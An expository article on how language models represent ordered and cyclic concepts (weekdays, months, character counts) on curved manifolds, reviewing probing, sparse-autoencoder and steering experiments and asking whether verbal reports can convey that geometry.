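# Curved and continuous representations in language models, and whether words can report them

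## Activations, features and the kinds of verbal report

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or fragment of a word. In between, it works with long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study these lists to find out what a model represents and how it arrives at its output. For some years they looked mostly for concepts that are present or absent, such as "this text is in Arabic". Other concepts, such as days, months, colours and the number of characters on a line, have an order or a cycle. Models often store the values of such a concept as neighbouring points on a curve, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday.

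Curved representations are difficult for anyone trying to understand a model through words. Most of what people learn about the inside of a model comes as text, whether short labels on its parts, the model's own statements, or descriptions by a second model. The word "Tuesday" picks out one point on the curve. It is harder to determine how much of the rest of the curve any of this text conveys, and asking that question precisely requires some defined terms.

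### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's main AI assistants, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens to the vector along the way. Each part reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

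h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Here, an activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one token position and one layer.

An activation is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, so it can be described geometrically. A single entry of the residual stream usually means little. Elhage and colleagues noted that rotating the whole space, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Because no individual axis is special, researchers look for directions and larger structures instead.

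### A feature as one direction with a strength

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that activations encode in a regular way. Under the older linear representation hypothesis, each feature i has a fixed direction φᵢ, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where αᵢ is the strength of feature i on a given input. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates two claims in this hypothesis, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that the model's state is a simple sum of a few representations at a time. Circular and curved representations challenge only the first claim.

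Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents features as directions that are only nearly at right angles and interfere little because few features are active at once. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example with five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, a reading along direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, because feature 2 adds 0.31.

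Researchers' tools for finding and testing features include linear probes and steering. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. In Levine's example, researchers stop the model after "The keys on the table" and test whether a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold exactly when the subject is plural. Steering means changing an activation during a run to see how the output changes. In this example, researchers would add a vector and check whether "are" becomes more likely relative to "is". A probe can succeed even when steering has no effect, because the probe may pick up something that accompanies the property but that the model never uses. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, add that a probe can learn the task itself, so that high accuracy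 partly reflects the probe's own training.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Activations can be plotted along the first two or three directions. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how good a summary this is. It is the share of the variation among activations that a reconstruction recovers, from 0 for always guessing the mean to 1 for a perfect copy.

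A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder computes strengths z = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and its decoder multiplies each strength by a direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the method is attractive because one training run yields millions of features, whereas a probe or steering vector may need a dataset built for each concept.

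### Features with many values

Presence and strength are enough to describe a feature like "is in Arabic", but for "day of the week" we also need to know which day. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) therefore defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. The set may contain a single value, which is the older kind of feature, or it may be an interval, a circle or a tree. The paper assumes that each value has its own direction in activation space and that similar values have similar directions. Together, these directions form a feature manifold, a smooth curve or surface whose points represent values of one concept. The position along the manifold is called the coordinate.

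A manifold's intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to fix a point on it. The space it bends through can have more dimensions. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 but bends through the two dimensions of a plane. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters so far on a line of text. They found a curve of intrinsic dimension 1 that twists through six dimensions. Those six held 95% of the variance among 150 average activations, one for each character count.

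Two papers suggest why a model would use so many dimensions to represent one number. Gurnee and colleagues see it as a compromise, because a separate axis for every count would waste space and a single straight line would not keep the counts distinct enough. Modell and colleagues explain it by what later layers can compute. Layers begin by reading the activation linearly. If a value z lies on a gentle arc, a linear reading can recover z and little else. If the curve also moves along further directions in proportion to z², z³ and so on, one linear reading can produce any polynomial in z up to the highest power included.

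A linear probe can fit a curved representation almost perfectly. One fitted to the character count reached an R² of 0.985, although the representations of the counts do not lie along a line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) uses many probes to detect curvature. Each learned to recognise one value of the mean of a bell-shaped distribution, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. A probe trained at one value worked for nearby values and got steadily worse further along the curve.

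Researchers disagree about whether manifolds are basic units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that curved structure is compatible with features that each have one direction, as long as the curve can be rebuilt from them. In its examples, the curve can be recovered from the strengths of SAE features without using their directions. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), grants that a collection of one-direction features can probably describe any manifold. He prefers the manifold description when the the space between named points is also meaningful, as it would be if the activation for "midnight on Tuesday" fell between those for Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues use a statistical test, which counts a feature as truly multidimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two that are never active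 together. These sources differ over whether the curve or the set of directions is the better description, but none denies that the points lie on a curve.

### Seven days on a circle

In an idealised weekday ring, for example, the days run from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday. Day k lies on a circle of radius 1 at the angle 2πk/7, so consecutive days are about 51.4 degrees apart. The coordinates of day k are cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7).

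| Day | Angle | Coordinates in the plane | Straight-line distance from Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) | 0 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.87 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.56 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.95 |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1.95 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | 1.56 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.87 |

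The straight-line distance between two days d steps apart, counting the short way round, is 2·sin(πd/7). Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart in a straight line and 2π/7, or about 0.90, apart along the circle. Because seven is odd, no day has an exact opposite at distance 2. The farthest days are three steps apart, at a straight-line distance of 1.95.

Other layouts could store the same seven days. On a straight line from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, Sunday would be six times as far from Monday as Tuesday is. With each day at 1 on its own axis, every pair would be 1.41 apart, so Tuesday would be no closer to Monday than Friday is. All three layouts identify the day, but they imply different relationships between the days.

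A single direction is not enough to identify a day on the ring. Measured along the Monday direction, Monday gives 1.00, but Tuesday and Sunday both give 0.62. A second measurement at right angles to the first distinguishes them. On Anthropic's account, the distance from the centre expresses how strongly the feature is present, and the angle expresses its value. "Midnight on Tuesday" would then sit at 77.1 degrees, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

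The ring also makes some arithmetic easy. Rotating by 4π/7 moves any day two days forward, taking Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday. On the straight line, moving Saturday two days forward would go past the end, so getting back to Monday would need a special rule.

### What a geometry can carry

This small example contains four kinds of content, and later arguments depend on distinguishing them. The division is a working tool for those arguments, not a standard scheme in the field, though its first three parts follow distinctions that Modell and colleagues draw.

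**Position** is the current value, the fact that the activation now sits at Wednesday. A single coordinate holds all of it.

**Distances** are the relations among a concept's values, including values that are not currently active. The representation can preserve these distances even when straight-line measurements distort them. Modell and colleagues prove that lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the concept if the similarity of nearby directions depends only on how far apart their values are. On the ideal ring, with distances in the concept measured in days, the constant of proportionality is 2π/7.

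**Shape** refers to the properties of the curve that stay the same when it is stretched or bent without cutting or gluing, such as whether it is a closed loop or has two ends, and whether it branches. Squashing the ring into an ellipse changes the distances between points, but it is still a loop. Real activations show this kind of distortion. In the Mistral 7B model, the weekday loop looks circular in two dimensions but weaves through a third. Shapes also vary by concept. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and Niu (2025) compared candidate shapes for features that models use in reasoning about time, and found circles, lines and clusters that stayed stable across model families and sizes.

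A shape's **role** is the part it plays in a computation. Seeing a clear shape in a plot does not show that it has a role. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U shape that had no causal effect on the output. Evidence for a role comes from steering. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports moving activations smoothly between average points, such as the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens, with corresponding changes in the model's behaviour.

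### Four routes from an activation to words

The first route is the feature label, a short description such as "mentions of Monday" that a person or a language model gives a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. A label describes the feature in general, so to read a particular activation, one lists its active features with their labels and strengths. A label can sound right but be wrong about what a feature or neuron does. Ferrando and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, and later tests showed that those neurons had no causal influence over the concepts in the descriptions.

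Second, the model can answer a question about the world. Asked which day comes two days after Monday, it produces "Wednesday", perhaps by using the ring. This is a first-order readout because the answer is about the week, not about the geometry that shapes it.

A question about the model's own state or method calls for a self-description. Suppose the model explains "Wednesday" by saying that it counted forward two days. That explanation could be false even though the answer is correct, and the model could have based it on what people usually say about calendars rather than on its own activations. According to the privileged access hypothesis, a model can, with the right prompting, draw on internal information that outsiders could not reliably recover from its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, finds the evidence mixed. Models sometimes detect a concept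 that researchers have injected into their activations, but in one test they were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models.

The last route uses an activation decoder, a separate language model that researchers train to turn another model's activations into text. The two main kinds are activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. An earlier method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a run on a different prompt and lets the model continue in words. Decoders usually start as copies of the model under study, which tends to work better than starting from a different model, so this route is closer to self-description than it looks. The difference is that researchers give the decoder an activation as input, while a model describing itself can use only what its own later layers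 pick up.

Each of the four contents needs its own test of whether it survives a given route. Position is easy to score by comparing the reported day with the true one. Distances take many comparisons, because no single word can express them. A correct general statement about shape, such as "weekdays form a cycle", is weak evidence, because any model could have learned it from text. A statement about role needs an intervention to check it against. When a content fails to come through, the information may never have reached the process that wrote the words, which is a failure of access, or no text that a reader can understand could have expressed it, which is a failure of expressibility. The second is a real possibility, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a concept in a way that doesn't require it to have a natural human description.

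## The circle of weekdays and the circle of months

Real models contain something close to the ideal weekday ring, and a similar ring for the months. These two circles have become the standard examples of curved representations. Experiments show fairly clearly that a point on the circle identifies a day or a month. It has been harder to determine whether a model calculates with its circle, and whether the positions between neighboring days or months mean anything.

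### A definition that a program can test

Engels and colleagues, who presented their results at the ICLR conference in 2025, wanted to find multidimensional features without choosing the concepts in advance. For that they needed a definition that a program could apply to any cloud of points. In their scheme, a feature f assigns a point in d dimensions to each input on which it is active. One may rotate and shift the cloud of such points and then divide the coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift makes either of these equations true:

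p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b)

The first equation describes a separable feature, in which a and b are statistically independent. The paper's example is latitude and longitude. Every place has both, but they vary independently, so they count as two features. The second equation describes a mixture, in which δ(b) is a spike at zero, so b is zero on a share w of the inputs, and those inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breeds with one axis each would be a mixture, because a token that names a poodle is at zero on the beagle axis. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible.

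Real activations never satisfy such equations exactly, so two scores measure how close they come:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

I(a; b) is the mutual information between the two groups, or how much one can learn about b from knowing a. The minimum is taken over rotations, and in two dimensions the program tries 1,000 angles. M(f) is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow straight band, where v and c set the band's direction and position. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

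A circle scores well on both measures. However the circle is rotated, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible vertical ones, so the mutual information stays high. On an evenly filled circle, no band of this width can hold more than about 22% of the points. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon do slightly worse, at 2/7 or about 29%, because a band can run through two of them. Since separate clusters also score well, the scores don't show whether anything lies between the days.

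### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidates. An SAE could rebuild every point of a circle from two directions, but the sparsity penalty discourages this because it would need both almost every time. It does better by learning many directions spread around the circle and using a few at once. Neighbouring directions are similar, so grouping SAE directions by similarity should collect the whole circle in one group. The team then rebuilt each activation using only the directions in one group and examined the result with PCA and the two scores.

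In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, they sorted about 25,000 SAE directions from layer 7 into 1,000 groups. Days, months and years of the twentieth century each appeared in calendar order along a circle or arc. In a ranking of all 1,000 groups by a combination of the two scores, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. They used the same approach on Mistral 7B, a larger open model, and found circles for days and months at layer 8. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a flat ring.

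The team inspected roughly 500 groups in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral by eye and found few other shapes they could interpret. They could not tell whether models contain few multidimensional features or the method misses most of them.

### Moving a model to another day

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues looked for tasks that might depend on them. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every weekday with offsets of one to seven days and every month with offsets of one to twelve months.

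| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles, yet it does about as well as random guessing. Having the shape is not enough to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, the researchers trained a probe that maps the activation at the starting day or month onto a unit circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could reach later layers. If the plane encodes the day, the model should answer as if the question had named the new day.

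In early layers, moving the activation to a different day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about that day. This intervention usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the final token.

The plane the SAE found on ordinary text worked nearly as well as the trained probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, the model's preference for the original answer over the new one fell to −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the probe, where negative values mean the model favored the new answer. The SAE plane also worked better at other layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, whereas the layer-8 probe gave 0.03 and had no useful effect. The team also wrote points from all over the plane, including some well inside and outside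 the circle, into layer 5 of Mistral. The model's answers followed the angle of the point.

### The sum happens elsewhere

These interventions show that later layers use the circle to identify the day in the question, but not how the model gets from that day to the answer. A natural guess is that it rotates the circle. Small networks trained only on modular addition calculate with circles. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in late layers of Mistral, and suggested that the model might use a similar trigonometric method.

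Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums such as "6+8=".

The model combines the starting month and the offset in the MLP of layer 18 at the final token, where it produces its answer. Probes found a circle in every part of the network at the token that names the month, but they could not reliably find one at the final token until layers 22 to 25, so the circle for the answer appears after the addition.

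Copying activations between tasks gave stronger evidence. The researchers first found a small set of directions that held the result, eight dimensions for months and weekdays. They then copied the activations along those directions from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, this copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months it was about as accurate as the model is without intervention.

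The reverse transplant shows more directly what the model had computed. When the researchers copied the result of a month question into a plain addition prompt, the model printed the sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Sums of 3 and 15 came out as different numbers, although both lead to March. The transplant never made a month more likely. Even for questions such as "twenty months after October", which the model gets wrong, the transplant recovered the correct sum, 30, in 63% of cases, so the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

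Layer 18 does use circles for this addition. It represents the sum by its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but uses no cycle of 7 for weekdays or 12 for months. The sums 4 and 14 share the angle 144° in the cycle of 10, and the cycle of 20 separates them, at 72° and 252°. Feucht and colleagues traced most of this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%.

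This account is compatible with the earlier interventions, in which Engels and colleagues changed the starting day. Any procedure that takes the starting day as input will give a different answer when that day changes. Their experiments show that the ring supplies the starting day, and the later ones show that Llama's procedure is base-10 addition. This last finding covers only one model and questions that count forwards. The team behind it did not work out how the model converts 14 into February, and that step could use calendar geometry. When they steered with the number cycles directly, they had to enlarge them tenfold, which suggests that later layers also rely on something else.

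### Where the shape comes from

If Llama does not need the month circle for its arithmetic, something else must explain why the circle exists. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words appear near one another. For two months i and j, they assume

P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·C(distance between i and j)

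where the distance is the number of months between them, going the short way round the year. March and May then co-occur to the same extent as August and October, apart from how common each name is. The formula fits real text well.

In a 12-by-12 table built this way, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The basic patterns of such a table are sine and cosine waves around the year. A simple word-embedding model, which learns only from co-occurrence, stores the strongest patterns first. The slowest sine and cosine waves together trace a circle. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and bend the circle out of its plane, much as Modell and colleagues observed for the day and month curves in Mistral.

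Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The circle remained when they removed every sentence in which two months appear together, because many other words vary with the time of year and their statistics were enough to put the months in order.

A circle of months in a model's representations is therefore evidence about the text the model was trained on. Simple embeddings also contain such a circle, although they do no calendar arithmetic. A model could also learn from the same text to state that months form a cycle, without using the circle.

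### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

Every method described so far starts from seven named days or twelve named months, and researchers themselves draw the line connecting the points. In the theory of Modell and colleagues, a representation has the same connectedness as the concept it stands for. The theory predicts seven separate points if the model's concept is "one of seven days", and a continuous loop if it is "time of the week". When they gave one of OpenAI's text-embedding models all 365 dates from "1st January" to "31st December", the dates formed a loop, but there are no similar ready-made names for the points between weekdays.

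Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their weekday points sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, but they found hints of a continuous ring in Mistral 7B. The activation for Tuesday moved slightly towards Monday in phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and slightly towards Wednesday in phrases such as "very late on Tuesday". The word "weekend" landed between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" landed between December and January.

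Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) seemed to provide much better evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B weekday questions and averaged the activations at layer 28, near the end of its 32 layers, for each correct answer. They drew a smooth curve, called a spline, through all seven averages, and a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each day. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53.

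They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 small steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer went from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, and probability shifted gradually from each day to the next. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. An ideal ring shows why, since the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday lies only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, far from every day. A score for how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line for weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months.

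The team also chose a smooth path through the output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the weekday curve much better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42.

This result is strong evidence that following the curve is a good way to move Llama's answer smoothly from Monday to Thursday, but weaker evidence that the curve contains times between days. The outputs are probabilities for seven day names, so a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday can only appear as probability split between those two names. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they chose tasks in which the answers are the concept's own values, so the outputs directly reflect its geometry. Layer 28 is also close to the output, so a small change in the activation there affects the probabilities almost directly.

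### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim drew the same kind of spline, but steered early in the network, at layer 2, and measured the effect at layer 28. Most of their prompts were ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which do not call for a day name next. With these prompts, the seven day names together received only 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions.

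As the activation moved around the ring at constant speed, the output changed in steps. It barely changed while the activation was near a day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. The steps grew sharper from layer to layer, so they arise within the network and not just in the final conversion to probabilities. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother curve, in line with the earlier result.

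The researchers also measured sensitivity directly, as the size of the change at layer 28 caused by a tiny change at layer 2. Earlier work had found that activations from real inputs tend to lie on plateaus, regions where small changes have little effect. Sensitivity had seven low points around the weekday ring, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. For movement along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at them, Mistral 6.7 times, and the older GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. With all directions of movement combined, the contrast was much smaller, at 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01 respectively.

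The steps might merely reflect the vocabulary's seven separate day names. When the team removed those names from the output, the effect shrank, but the seven peaks remained. The words whose scores rose and fell most regularly with the seven days had nothing to do with weekdays. The steps also appeared when Gupta and colleagues used the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues and steered the day named in the question at layer 2.

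#### Time of day

A low-sensitivity test is indirect, so the team also looked for content that could fill the gaps between days, starting with clock time. They gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 clock hours and all seven days. If the ring represented time continuously through the week, the activation would move over a full day through the whole angle between neighbouring days, which ranges from 44 to 60 degrees. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, or about three hours on an evenly spaced ring. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

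The model does represent clock time, but about 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the ring. To see which of these representations the model uses, the team computed its predicted hour for prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. An equally large push along the off-ring direction that separates "late" from "early" made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the push.

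#### Uncertainty

The gaps might instead represent uncertainty about which day is right, which would fit the shared probabilities that Wurgaft and colleagues saw. The team wrote thousands of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the pair of days and the balance between them, and read the activation at the final full stop. On the ideal ring, an equal mix of Monday and Wednesday would point towards Tuesday, which the sentence rules out.

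Instead, the activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two named days and moved inwards as the sentence became less committed. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than for a fully committed sentence. For days two apart, their distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The angle hardly changed. The average offset from the nearest spoke was 0.19 days in one case and 0.22 in the other. When the sentence favoured the other day, between 76 and 95% of activations lay along that day's spoke.

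The same pattern appeared with percentages, odds and either/or wording. But the two spokes for neighbouring days are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. The sentences also describe uncertainty in the world, such as an irregular flight schedule, and a model may represent its own uncertainty about an answer differently.

#### Ordinary text

Finally, the team took nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text, each ending in a day name, and kept 32,799 of them for the analysis. Activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days, which made the gaps between days look filled. The researchers then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, and found that most of the scatter was a shift that the preceding text applied to all seven days alike. This shift moved the whole pattern without rotating it. Subtracting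 it reduced the scatter to 0.23 and revealed seven clusters with little between them.

The ring was also sharpest at the day name. At later tokens its radius shrank to roughly a tenth of its size there, so a model reporting the day later in the text would generally have to retrieve it by attending to the earlier token.

### What is there to report

The evidence now favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, but it does not settle the matter. Gupta and colleagues call low sensitivity an imperfect sign that an activation is natural, since nobody fully understands what causes plateaus. They tested only weekdays, which take separate values by nature and so may be the least likely place to find a continuous curve. The high sensitivity between days could also depend partly on how the spline was drawn, although that would be a problem for anyone who relies on such splines. The web-text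 test could not detect points like the "weekend" that Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday, because every excerpt ended in a day name. However, that point may itself be a separate named state, and it does not show that the rest of the arc has a meaning.

A verbal report of an activation at Tuesday needs to convey the day and, in some contexts, a degree of commitment to that day. Phrases like "probably Tuesday" can express both reasonably well. The circular arrangement describes how the seven activations relate to one another, and a complete account would have to mention it, as well as the fact that Llama does calendar arithmetic by a different method. But a report that never includes a phrase like "Tuesday and a half" may be leaving nothing out. Researchers who pick a point midway between two days on the fitted curve and ask a model or a decoder to describe it may be asking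 about a state that the model never enters on its own. In that case, a vague or inconsistent description would be poor evidence that words had failed to capture the geometry.

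## Counts, numbers and other magnitudes on curved lines

The gaps between weekdays may be empty because text contains names for only seven days. The number of characters on a line of text, however, passes through dozens of values as a model reads, and ordinary documents contain all of them. Whole numbers and estimated averages also have many values in a natural order. Language models represent all three magnitudes along curved lines, and experiments show that the models use positions along the whole length of these lines.

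### Knowing when a line is full

Many emails, code files and court rulings break their lines at a fixed width. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its punctuation, so the model should predict a line break. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit on the current line.

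This is harder for a model than for a person, because the model receives tokens and cannot see the page. It has to work out how many characters are on the line so far, how wide the line is, how many characters remain and how long the next word is. Haiku represents each of these quantities on its own one-dimensional curve.

### Why the curve ripples

Haiku represents the count of characters so far on a curve that bends through six dimensions, which avoids the problems of a straight line or a circle. On a straight line, 150 counts with a fixed gap between neighbours would stretch to about 150 times that gap. Activations would become very long, and because the model rescales activations to a standard length before most computations, the far end of the line would be squeezed together. A circle avoids the long activations but crowds the counts. If 150 counts are spaced evenly on a circle of radius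 1, neighbours are only 0.042 apart.

Suppose that each count c instead has three pairs of coordinates, with θ = 2πc/150:

v(c) = (1/√3) · (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)

Every point is still at distance 1 from the centre, but neighbours are now 0.090 apart, more than twice as far as on the circle. The curve is longer because it weaves through six dimensions instead of two. This weaving looks like a ripple when seen in two or three dimensions.

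When counts are represented in only a few dimensions, distant counts interfere with each other. The similarity of two counts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For counts d apart, it is (cos φ + cos 2φ + cos 3φ)/3, where φ = 2πd/150. It falls from 1 for identical counts to −0.44 for counts about 31 apart, rises to 0 at 50 apart, and falls again to −0.33 at 75 apart. Some of this rebound is unavoidable with so few dimensions, whereas 150 dimensions would allow each count to resemble its neighbours and be unrelated to all the others. Gurnee and colleagues call the rebound ringing, and they found it in Haiku's average activations as well as in their probes.

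They also produced the ripple in a simulation without a language model. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. The ripple therefore seems to come from packing many ordered values into a few dimensions, and to have little to do with characters in particular.

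Unlike this ideal curve, Haiku's real curve has two ends and separates high counts less finely than low ones. Even so, waves like those in the formula explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number. Ten learned features, each active over one range of counts, trace nearly the same curve.

The count is approximate. After layer 1, probes that chose among all 150 values had a typical error of five characters, although the representation becomes sharper over the following layers.

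### Turning one curve against another

To detect that a line is nearly full, the model's attention heads compare the count at the current token with the line width, which the model stores at earlier line breaks. Each head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. It takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

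Before any attention head acts on them, the direction for a count of i characters lines up best with the direction for a width of i characters, with a cosine of only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights raise the best match to nearly 1 and match each count to a slightly larger width. At any width, the head then attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost as long as the previous one.

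The ideal curve shows how a head can do this with a linear operation. Moving s characters along the curve means rotating in its three planes by 2πs/150, 4πs/150 and 6πs/150. If R is this combined rotation, the dot product of v(k) with R·v(i) depends only on k − i − s and is largest when s characters remain. On a straight line, the dot product would multiply the count by the width. A count of 42 on a 50-character line and a count of 35 on a 60-character line would both give 2,100, although 8 characters remain on the first line and 25 on the second.

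One boundary head's output is ambiguous because it is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Haiku combines several heads with different shifts, and their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining. Two dimensions hold 92% of the curve's variance.

Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. Adding the two vectors gives a grid, and a flat boundary through it separates the words that fit from those that do not. When the researchers applied a boundary based on average activations to individual tokens, its AUC was 0.91, meaning that it ranked a random place where a break belongs above a random place where it does not 91% of the time.

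### Changing the count

Three interventions support this account. Setting the count's dimensions to zero in one early layer made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters remaining.

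The third intervention changed only the input text. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. When the team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the heads attended partly to the inserted string, and the model no longer reliably predicted the break. The researchers had expected this error from the mechanism. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had moderate effects. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly associated with code or separators, and many of them also drew attention from the heads.

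*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. When the model writes a sentence of a requested length, three heads in layer 18 respond at different distances from the end, much like Haiku's boundary heads. The same heads track the length of DNA sequences and random strings, where the model has to infer the target length from earlier examples. Their keys and queries lie on matching curves, as in Haiku. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of two long strings with activations from shorter ones, the model ended the next string at roughly the shorter length.

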